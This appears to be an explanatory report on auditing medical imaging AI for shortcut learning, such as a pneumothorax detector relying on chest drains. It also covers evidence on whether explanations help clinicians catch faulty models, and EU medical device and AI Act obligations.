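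The most informative groups are often tiny. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had only 16 real test images that showed a drain but no pneumothorax. If a detector got eight of them right, its true accuracy on such patients could be from about 25% to 75%. Testing many groups also produces gaps by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup gaps as leads that need confirmation in a larger sample.

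### Hiding the disease

An auditor can also cover the part of the image where the disease appears. If the model still scores well, it must be using something else. The auditor needs to know where the disease appears, but not which shortcut the model has learned.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images:

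1. The full X-ray
2. The X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
3. The X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
4. Only the lungs, cut out along their outline
5. Only the rectangle around the lungs

They then tested each network on all five versions. The rectangles matter because a lung blacked out along its outline still shows its shape.

When the test images were masked the same way as the training images, every network detected effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, a disease of the lungs themselves, the network trained on images with the whole rectangle masked still reached an AUC of 0.74.

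The network trained on full images is closest to what a developer would sell. For effusion, it scored 0.86 with the lungs blacked out but only 0.47 with only the lungs visible. The 0.47 may be partly an artefact, because the network was not trained on images of lungs against a black background and the outline may have cut off useful detail at the edges. With the full rectangle visible, it scored 0.91. The high score without the lungs is harder to attribute to an artefact.

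Some legitimate signs of disease might appear outside the lungs, so the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the test images. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This was a small test with one reader, but it suggests the networks were using something other than the signs doctors look for.

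Explanations only partly revealed what that was. SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers in some patients with enlarged hearts, which is easy to understand. In images without lungs, they highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason, so they did not explain the problem that masking had exposed.

The networks trained on images without lungs scored 0.51 to 0.63 on 22,004 full X-rays from the NIH collection, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for the network trained on full images. These results are consistent with the networks relying on shortcuts specific to the Spanish data. But these networks were never trained on full X-rays, which may account for part of the drop.

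The same team ran the test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 with a whole rectangle removed. With only the disc visible, the score was 0.78, better than the 0.68 for full images. An auditor would probably have concluded that the model relied on the correct part of the image.

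A further test cast doubt on that. The researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently responding to size. Doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre, but disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and it varies between populations. This network was trained only on cut-out discs, which made size unusually easy to learn, so one trained on full photographs might not rely on it. Still, the result shows that a model can pass a masking test because it uses the correct region of the image, even if it relies on the wrong feature of that region.

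More recent studies have applied similar tests to models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer. One model answered yes regardless of the image. Another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four others kept about half of their originally correct answers, even though the swap had made them wrong. A medical model given only the text of the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the models given the X-rays.

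In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used image editing to remove only the lesion. The table shows the range across nine commercial models.

| Image shown | Models that reported the finding |
|---|---|
| Lesion present | 82.9% to 88.8% of images |
| Lesion erased | 41.1% to 61.6% of 219 images |
| No lesion to begin with | 9.0% to 30.9% of 288 images |
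| Blank | None |

The models used the lesion to some extent. They answered "absent" or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often after the lesion was erased than after a control edit. But all nine would have passed a test with blank images. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing medical images with blank ones cut the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%. Such a drop shows that a model uses the image, but not that it uses the diseased part.

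Developers can also use masking as a repair, by training a model only on the lungs. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), however, unmasked images gave the best average AUC, 0.794. The test and training images came from the same collection, so shortcuts may have contributed to that lead.

### Scanners, hospitals and matched patients

An auditor can train a separate model to predict the scanner or hospital from the image, as in the metal-tag study, but success shows only that a shortcut is available. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) also tested whether the disease model uses the shortcut.

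One study used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The researchers trained models to predict 20 things from each image: fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of the hospital's work, such as the scanner, the department and the waiting time. All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture. Hospital details known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. This is plausible because hospitals send patients to different departments and machines depending on how urgent their condition seems.

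The researchers then checked whether the fracture model depended on these associations. They matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with an image without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible, then recalculated the AUC on the matched images.

| What they matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
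| All patient traits and hospital details | 0.52 |

The fully matched result is no better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. A developer who had balanced only age and sex would have seen almost no change.

However, this was a weak model. The researchers shrank the images to 299 × 299 pixels, passed them through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced each image to ten numbers. Eight of those numbers correlated more strongly with the scanner than with any other variable the researchers examined. This processing could easily have erased a fracture line, so the study is better evidence for the test than for how commercial products behave.

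The researchers repeated the matching on an Australian hip-fracture detector, which scored 0.99 with either random or matched controls. It was trained on about twice as many images and examined the hip joint at much higher resolution, but the researchers had fewer recorded variables to match. The detector passed this test even though, as the subgroup analysis found, it missed subtle fractures more often than other fractures.

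As a quicker check, auditors sometimes plot the images or activations in two dimensions and look for clusters. In one such plot by Liu and colleagues, brain scans separate clearly by hospital. But a plot without clusters is weak evidence that the groups can't be distinguished. In their 2025 comparison of six chest X-ray models, Sourget and colleagues saw no clear pattern by patients' sex in the plots, yet a small classifier could predict sex from every model's activations with an AUC of at least 0.86.

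### A complete audit of the drain detector

Liu and colleagues combine these tests into a full audit, based on an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. They also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, such as by identifying a pneumothorax from the chest drain.

Applied to that detector, the audit has six steps:

1. Define what the system is for and what it should improve.
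2. List possible failures and rank them.
3. Collect test data, earlier results and a description of the training data.
4. Test for the listed failures.
5. Review errors and explanations for failures that nobody listed.
6. Confirm each suspicion, then repair, restrict or withdraw the system.

Suppose the detector is meant to alert emergency doctors to an untreated pneumothorax. Anyone who follows such a patient through the hospital will realise that treatment leaves a drain on later X-rays, so drains belong on the list of possible problems. In a published audit of a hip-fracture detector, the auditors scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. On that scale, missing an untreated pneumothorax might score 4 on both, or 16 if multiplied. A false alarm caused by a drain in a patient whose lung has recovered might score 2 for severity and 3 for frequency, or 6. Such scores only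 set priorities, and Liu and colleagues warn against using them as a safety threshold.

The high score justifies paying someone to label the drains. With those labels, the auditor can find the problem by comparing patients with and without a drain, without using an explanation method.

Explanations become useful when the auditor reviews the remaining errors. In the hip-fracture audit, the auditors found at this stage that many mistakes involved abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. They then labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. For the pneumothorax detector, heat maps of the false alarms might highlight ECG leads, which would add another possible failure to the list. Liu and colleagues include heat maps in this review but say that such tools are not powerful enough to assess risk by themselves.

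### Turning a heat map into evidence

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that a heat map is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in plain words that predicts the model's output on new images. They say a good explanation must be open to criticism, hard to alter without losing its predictive power, and independent of its proposer's authority. For example, "The detector's score rises when a drain is present, even if the lung is normal" can be proved wrong, whereas "The detector looks at the left side of the chest" fails because it would fit almost any result.

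The researchers tried this on a published model that estimates risk from microscope images of bowel cancer. According to the existing explanation, well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered the score, while tumour cells mixing with fat raised it. The team slid a small window across the tissue so that one of these features gradually came into view. The score rose with fat, as predicted, but it also rose with healthy glands and, in the example shown, with immune cells, so two of the three claims failed at least once. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because other tissue leaves the window as new tissue enters.

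They also measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output. The language model GPT-4o described each of 132 image patches, then used the description and the explanation to predict whether the risk score was high or low. A deliberately irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55. The detailed medical explanation gave 0.62, as did a simple one that mentioned only tumour and immune cells. The method could therefore distinguish relevant explanations from an irrelevant one, but it could not show whether the extra medical detail was correct.

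For the drain detector, the auditor can write down what competing explanations predict before editing any images.

| Change to the X-ray | Model relies on the drain | Model relies on the collapsed lung | Model relies on other equipment, such as ECG leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the collapse, keep the drain | Score stays high | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Remove the drain, keep the collapse | Score falls | Score stays high | Score stays high |
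| Add a drain to a healthy patient | Score rises | Score stays low | Score stays low |

Pérez-García and colleagues carried out the first of these tests. Their image generator had learned that drains and pneumothoraces go together, so an instruction to remove one could remove both. They therefore gave it two outlines, one marking the area to change and the other marking the drain to keep. A detector trained on data in which drains almost always accompanied pneumothorax was right on 93.3% of ordinary test images. On 628 edited images with a drain but no pneumothorax, it was right on only 17.9% and falsely reported a pneumothorax on the rest.

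Poor editing could have left traces of the pneumothorax, so the researchers tested a second detector that had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that most of the edits had worked. The first detector was clearly not relying on the collapsed lung alone. But any ECG leads would have stayed in the picture along with the drain, so the other two edits are needed to show that the drain was responsible.

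Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, took the opposite approach and used software to add diseases to normal X-rays. All four models they tested raised their scores for diseases that the team had not asked the software to add. Part of that rise may have been correct, because radiologists saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other conditions. Auditors therefore need to check the edited images as carefully as the model.

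An auditor can also change the data, for example by retraining the detector on a set where drains are equally common among sick and healthy patients. If performance on patients without drains improves, that supports the drain explanation, and the retraining may also fix the defect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) found that rebalancing worked better when combined with training that separates the disease signal from the false cue, with a similar amount of computation. A hospital can't retrain a purchased product, but it can limit its use to certain patients, require a second reading, or have staff switch it off if its performance falls below a set minimum.

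### Access, expert time and computing cost

The table compares these tests with the main explanation methods. "Interface" means that the auditor can submit images and receive scores but can't inspect the model.

| Method | Access needed | Expert time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Interface, labelled cases from elsewhere | Labelling the disease, if records don't | One run per image |
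| Subgroup results | Model outputs, a label for the attribute | Minutes if recorded, otherwise labelling | Almost none |
| Masking an existing model's images | Interface, outlines of the anatomy | Low if software draws the outlines | One run per masked image |
| Predicting the scanner | Images and scanner records, but not the model | Low | Training one small model |
| Matching patients | Model outputs, detailed records | Choosing what to match | Almost none |
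| Image editing | Interface, an image generator | Checking the edits | Under 2 seconds per image with RoentMod on a consumer graphics card |
| SHAP on image regions | Interface | Interpreting the maps | 1,000 runs per image in the masking study |
| Gradient maps and Grad-CAM | Weights | Interpreting the maps | Low |
| TCAV | Weights, examples of the concept | Collecting the examples | Low |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Checking the feature labels | Training a second network |
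| Counterfactual generator trained on the classifier | Weights | About five hours per dermatologist in the skin-cancer audit | A week to a month on one graphics card |
| Influential training images | Weights and training data | Comparing images | High for large models |

For 1,000 X-rays, masking takes 1,000 extra runs, while SHAP with the settings above takes a million. This matters if the vendor charges for each request. RadEdit's editing takes more work than it seems to, because the team first had to train a generator on 487,680 X-rays and needed outlines of the pneumothorax and drain.

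Liu and colleagues consider an interface sufficient for most of an audit. They give the training data low priority because errors on training cases often have little to do with errors in use, and they ask instead for a detailed description of how the developer collected the data. Their position is reasonable for confirming a suspected shortcut but less convincing for finding an unknown one, because several of the most useful search methods, including sparse autoencoders and counterfactual generators trained on the classifier, need the model's weights. A hospital with only an interface can test for drains as well as the developer can, but it has fewer ways to discover a cue that nobody suspects.

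## Do explanations help clinicians notice that a system is wrong?

A doctor who gets an alert from the pneumothorax detector during a night shift can't audit the detector. The doctor has one patient, little time, no access to the model and no defect-free model to compare it with. If the software displays a heat map, the doctor sees only the one for that patient, whereas an auditor can compare hundreds. But the doctor can examine the patient, and so may catch an error that no auditor tested for.

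Supporters of bedside explanations hope they will make a system's errors easier to catch. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare AI systems with laboratory tests. Doctors know the chemical reaction behind a blood test but can't explain an individual result. An AI system can list the features behind each prediction, so a doctor can check them for signs of a mistake.

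Even when an explanation shows a sign of a defect, the doctor still has to recognise it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables, and one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. An engineer who sees this in a list of predictors for all patients will probably worry that the model may do worse at hospitals with different visiting habits, but a doctor who sees it in the explanation for one dying patient may find it sensible.

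### What doctors see on the screen

Many products on the market show no explanation. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed 104 AI products for reading medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage products, which flag suspicious scans so that a doctor looks at them sooner. These products report only whether they have flagged a scan and don't mark where the problem is.

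When a product offered an explanation, it usually marked a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, and one displayed similar images from its training data. None offered counterfactual images.

McNamara and colleagues classified explanations by what the user sees, so they counted a box around a lesion as an explanation. The box shows where the software locates the disease, which may not be what its score depends on. For example, a collapsed-lung detector whose score depends on chest drains could still draw its box around the collapsed lung.

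Radiologists may read more into these displays than they contain. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, one radiologist said that a heat map boosted confidence "because I can see what it saw". The reliability tests described earlier give little support for the belief that a heat map shows this. Another radiologist wanted the software to explain how it reached its answer.

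Developers rarely seem to test different explanations with the people who will use them. In *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues found 11 studies that involved hospital staff in developing explainable decision support tools. Only four of these specifically tested different explanation techniques with the staff.

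### A deliberately biased model

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

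The researchers showed each clinician two patients without AI predictions, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. They randomly chose which clinicians would also see heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
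|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and the heat maps prevented little of that loss, if any. The difference of about two points between the last two rows was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss to argue for verification over explanation. But clinicians without heat maps lost at least as much accuracy, so this experiment doesn't show that explanations made anyone less accurate.

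According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density. The maps contained a clue to the defect, but to catch it, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone, connect low bone density with old age, and conclude that the model was responding to age. Ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlighted rib can easily be mistaken for highlighted lung. An auditor comparing maps from older and younger patients would have had a much better chance of catching the defect.

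A hospital could miss such a defect if it looked only at average accuracy. Based on the table, a model with heat maps would improve overall accuracy as long as its bias affected fewer than about a third of patients (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 0.33). If the bias affected only patients over 80, the hospital's average diagnostic accuracy could rise even as accuracy for those patients fell.

Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which left little chance to notice a pattern. A doctor who used the same product for months might become suspicious.

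### Quicker agreement, right or wrong

Some kinds of explanation make doctors agree with the software faster. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Prinster and colleagues asked 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system. Each doctor got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. Some saw a box around the important area, while others saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Three radiologists on the research team had prepared the explanations by hand.

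| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Correct | Typical image | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Typical image | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct, but there is no sign that they helped when it was wrong. The small difference in favour of typical images could be due to chance, since the experiment included few wrong suggestions. Boxes also led doctors to agree with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The doctors didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed this influence.

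Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. The doctors diagnosed it correctly in 297 of 313 readings (95%) when the AI advice identified it, but in 26 of 115 (23%) when the advice suggested pneumonia instead, although they had to open the X-ray before they could see the advice. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show how many would have found the pneumothorax on their own. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation.

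Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers some reason to trust the rest.

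Even a correct explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped people when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong, but misled them into agreeing when the advice was wrong and the explanation was correct. For example, software might highlight a cloudy area that really is in the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A doctor who sees the cloudy area may then accept the diagnosis without checking whether it is pneumonia.

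### Explanations that helped

Other experiments have had better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites one in which clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Because the measure combines the two, the improvement could have come mainly from accepting more correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice.

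*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two of these found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

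The table lists some of the most informative experiments in the review. The experiment with 92 radiologists was not among the 51 studies because it used hand-designed explanations.

| Participants | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | SmoothGrad heat maps | Accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with heat maps added |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasing detail, up to tumour location with confidence | More detail lowered accuracy |
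| 45 emergency doctors in routine work | Grad-CAM maps on X-rays for COVID-19 | Doctors did not change their diagnoses |
| 92 radiologists making 2,760 decisions | Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes | No reduction in over-reliance on wrong suggestions |
| 10 clinicians | Several formats, including SHAP | 86% compliance, even on cases the AI had misclassified |
| 16 clinicians | Similar past cases | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
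| 10 clinicians | Evidence for and against a diagnosis | Better accuracy and better-judged trust |

The neurosurgeons' extra gain from heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of the maps changed for the worse.

The last two rows show the two studies that found a safety benefit. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because they make doctors compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted area. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 26 participants in total. In Prinster and colleagues' much larger experiment, doctors who compared the X-ray with a typical image still diagnosed only about a quarter of cases correctly when the AI's advice was wrong. However, that image supported the AI's suggestion, while the more successful format also presented evidence against it.

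The effect of explanations also seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which lay people who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Both results would make sense if explanations mainly make advice more convincing, which helps novices only when the advice is right.

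None of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review followed clinicians over time, so it is unclear whether clinicians learn to recognise a product's mistakes or stop looking at its explanations.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations of individual cases give doctors false reassurance. A heat map shows where the model responded but not why, so the doctor has to work out the reason. People tend to assume that the model used the same evidence they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues preferred thorough testing, although they accepted that explanations could help developers audit a model.

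The heat map experiments largely support this argument, but the argument is weaker for scores with readable inputs. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a hypothetical hospital doctor who receives a pneumonia model with the asthma flaw. If the screen showed that asthma had lowered the patient's predicted risk, the doctor could object without any technical knowledge.

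Experiments on prescribing are less encouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow the advice. Several participants complained that the variables listed in the explanations made no physiological sense, so at least some had read the explanations critically. But the paper cites a test of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

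Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, examined 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. One camp would rely on tested accuracy, as doctors already do with drugs such as lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it can be explained could lead to deaths.

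Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. They cite an eye-disease model that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

The other camp holds that clinicians must be able to question a result. They argue that if the software contradicts a doctor's diagnosis without an explanation, the doctor has no rational way to decide which diagnosis is right. Their opponents answer that the software's output is only one piece of evidence, which the doctor can weigh against symptoms, tests and experience.

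Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree with the first camp. They oppose unexplained systems that decide on their own, but see no general need for explanations when a clinician makes the decision. They point out that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and that doctors use these guidelines without following them blindly. They also argue that a doctor can judge whether a model suits a patient by comparing the patient with the people in the training data.

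That comparison would not have exposed the reliance on chest drains. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax might match the training data in age, sex and ethnicity. The doctor would need to know that the detector performs badly on patients without drains, and only someone who had tested for this could tell them.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that requiring explanations can never improve performance, because the best explainable model can at most equal the best model of any kind. This holds for the best possible models, but developers work with limited data and may never find them. On the pneumonia data, the readable additive model was about as accurate as the opaque ones. A model can also score higher on a test by exploiting a shortcut, which does not help the patient.

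Showing explanations to clinicians is therefore a poor substitute for finding defects before release. For the pneumothorax detector, a warning that it misses most pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain would probably help a doctor more than a heat map.

### Explanations as legal protection

Doctors may want explanations even if these don't improve their diagnoses, because they expect to be held responsible for the outcome. Blackman and Veerapen's review includes the argument that a doctor who is sued after following or rejecting a model's advice can't justify that choice without knowing why the model gave that advice. Others reply that a court would ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, which doesn't require knowing how every tool works.

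For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, several of them still in specialist training. They showed the physicians a mock patient record with an AI recommendation about a drug and asked, without mentioning the law, what mistakes the computer and its users might make. All ten worried that doctors would follow the software without thinking, which could count as negligence.

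Several physicians described how they already protect themselves. One felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after talking to a specialist or noting in the record that they had reviewed the specialist's documentation. They were less sure what to write down about an AI recommendation. Another worried that a recorded decision to reject the AI's advice could be used against them in a lawsuit.

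The physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study looked for explanations in the patient's history, trusted reference works and other doctors' notes, as well as in the box labelled "explanation". One said they would doubt everything else on the screen if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug. Mansi and Riedl therefore recommend showing AI explanations alongside sources that doctors already trust.

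Most of the ten doctors interviewed said they would disregard the software if it disagreed with them, partly because following it might expose them to more liability. Disregarding it would protect patients from bad advice, but would also stop the software from correcting a doctor's mistake. However, doctors may not act as they say they would in interviews. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites 2021 research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

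Less experienced doctors may find it hardest to challenge an AI system's wrong answer. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised concerns about AI systems that are wrong but sound certain. A consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer.

An explanation kept in the patient's record could also be used against the doctor. If a doctor follows the biased pneumonia model and an 82-year-old with heart failure gets the wrong treatment, the patient's lawyer could point to the heat map's bright patches over the bones and argue that the warning was on the screen. The doctor could cite Jabbour and colleagues' results to argue that most clinicians would have missed it.

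## What must developers test and explain before sale?

To sell the pneumothorax detector in the European Union, a developer must comply with medical device law and, from August 2028, the AI Act. In the United States, it needs authorisation from the FDA. All these rules call for testing and risk management, but none requires a heat map, SHAP values or any other particular explanation method.

### The Medical Device Regulation

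The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), sorts products into classes by risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa, or to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a notified body, must assess the developer's evidence before sale.

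The developer has to list known and foreseeable hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and update the analysis once the product is in use. The MDR also requires the developer to reduce risks through safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and warnings last. If retraining the detector on data balanced for drains fixes the problem, the developer can't print a warning instead.

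The MDR requires developers to verify and validate software in line with the state of the art. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A detector specified to reach an AUC of 0.90 on a mix of treated and untreated patients could pass verification but fail validation, because emergency doctors need it to find the untreated ones.

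After sale, the developer must collect and analyse data on the product's performance and report serious incidents. Missed diagnoses are hard to catch this way. When the detector fails to raise an alert, people may not connect the delay in treatment to the software unless someone later compares its outputs with the final diagnoses.

These MDR duties already cover the reliance on chest drains. Researchers described the problem in 2019, so a developer starting work today could hardly call it unforeseeable. The AI Act adds detailed rules on training data and automation bias, which the MDR lacks.

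### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats a medical AI system as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The Act's main duties fall on the provider (the developer) and the deployer (usually the hospital). The last column of the table below shows one way these duties could apply to the drain detector.

| Article | Main duty | For the pneumothorax detector |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and test before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Set a minimum sensitivity for patients without drains before running the test |
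| Article 10, data | Document where the data came from and what they are supposed to measure, and examine them for bias | Report how many pneumothorax patients at each hospital had a drain |
| Article 13, transparency | Tell deployers how accurate the system is and what may reduce its accuracy | Give the results with and without drains |
| Article 14, human oversight | Enable the people overseeing the system to notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias | Test whether emergency doctors notice missed cases |

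Article 9 requires developers to set a metric in advance and to choose one that suits the system's intended purpose. A developer that sets a target for overall AUC meets the first requirement, and the detector may well reach that target. But for a product meant to find untreated pneumothoraces, sensitivity in patients without drains is the obvious choice.

Article 10 covers faulty labels more directly than any explanation method could. A developer that used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need would have to write down that assumption, so a reviewer could question it.

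Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law protects strictly, as it does health data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the conditions for using such data to detect and correct bias. Developers may use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Hospitals may now run such checks too, under the same safeguards, but the provision doesn't require them to.

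Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one way to help people understand an output. Heat maps are one such tool, but Jabbour and colleagues found no significant evidence that they helped clinicians resist a biased model. A user test that includes wrong predictions would give a developer much better evidence that doctors can oversee the product.

### The timetable, and the dispute over medical devices

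The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for European Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and device law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules on which overlapping duties developers may skip |
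| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The 2027 rules could shorten the list of duties, but the Commission may limit a requirement only if device law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall.

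Older products are exempt by type and model, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. If the developer lawfully sells one copy of the detector in July 2028, it can keep selling identical copies after August without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This gives the developer a reason not to retrain the model to remove its reliance on drains, because retraining might count as such a change. The MDR would still require the developer to deal with a known risk.

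Lawmakers also argued about whether the AI Act should apply directly to medical devices. The Act lists other product laws in two sections. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, most of the Act doesn't apply, and lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the product's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

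Parliament wanted to include the AI requirements in device law, which would have given developers a single procedure. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Council's preference for parallel duties prevailed. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the move to Section B, arguing that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning.

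The dispute continues in a separate reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites an expert at the testing company TÜV SÜD who expects AI requirements to move into an annex of the device regulations. RAPS also reports, in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The reform was not yet law in early December 2026.

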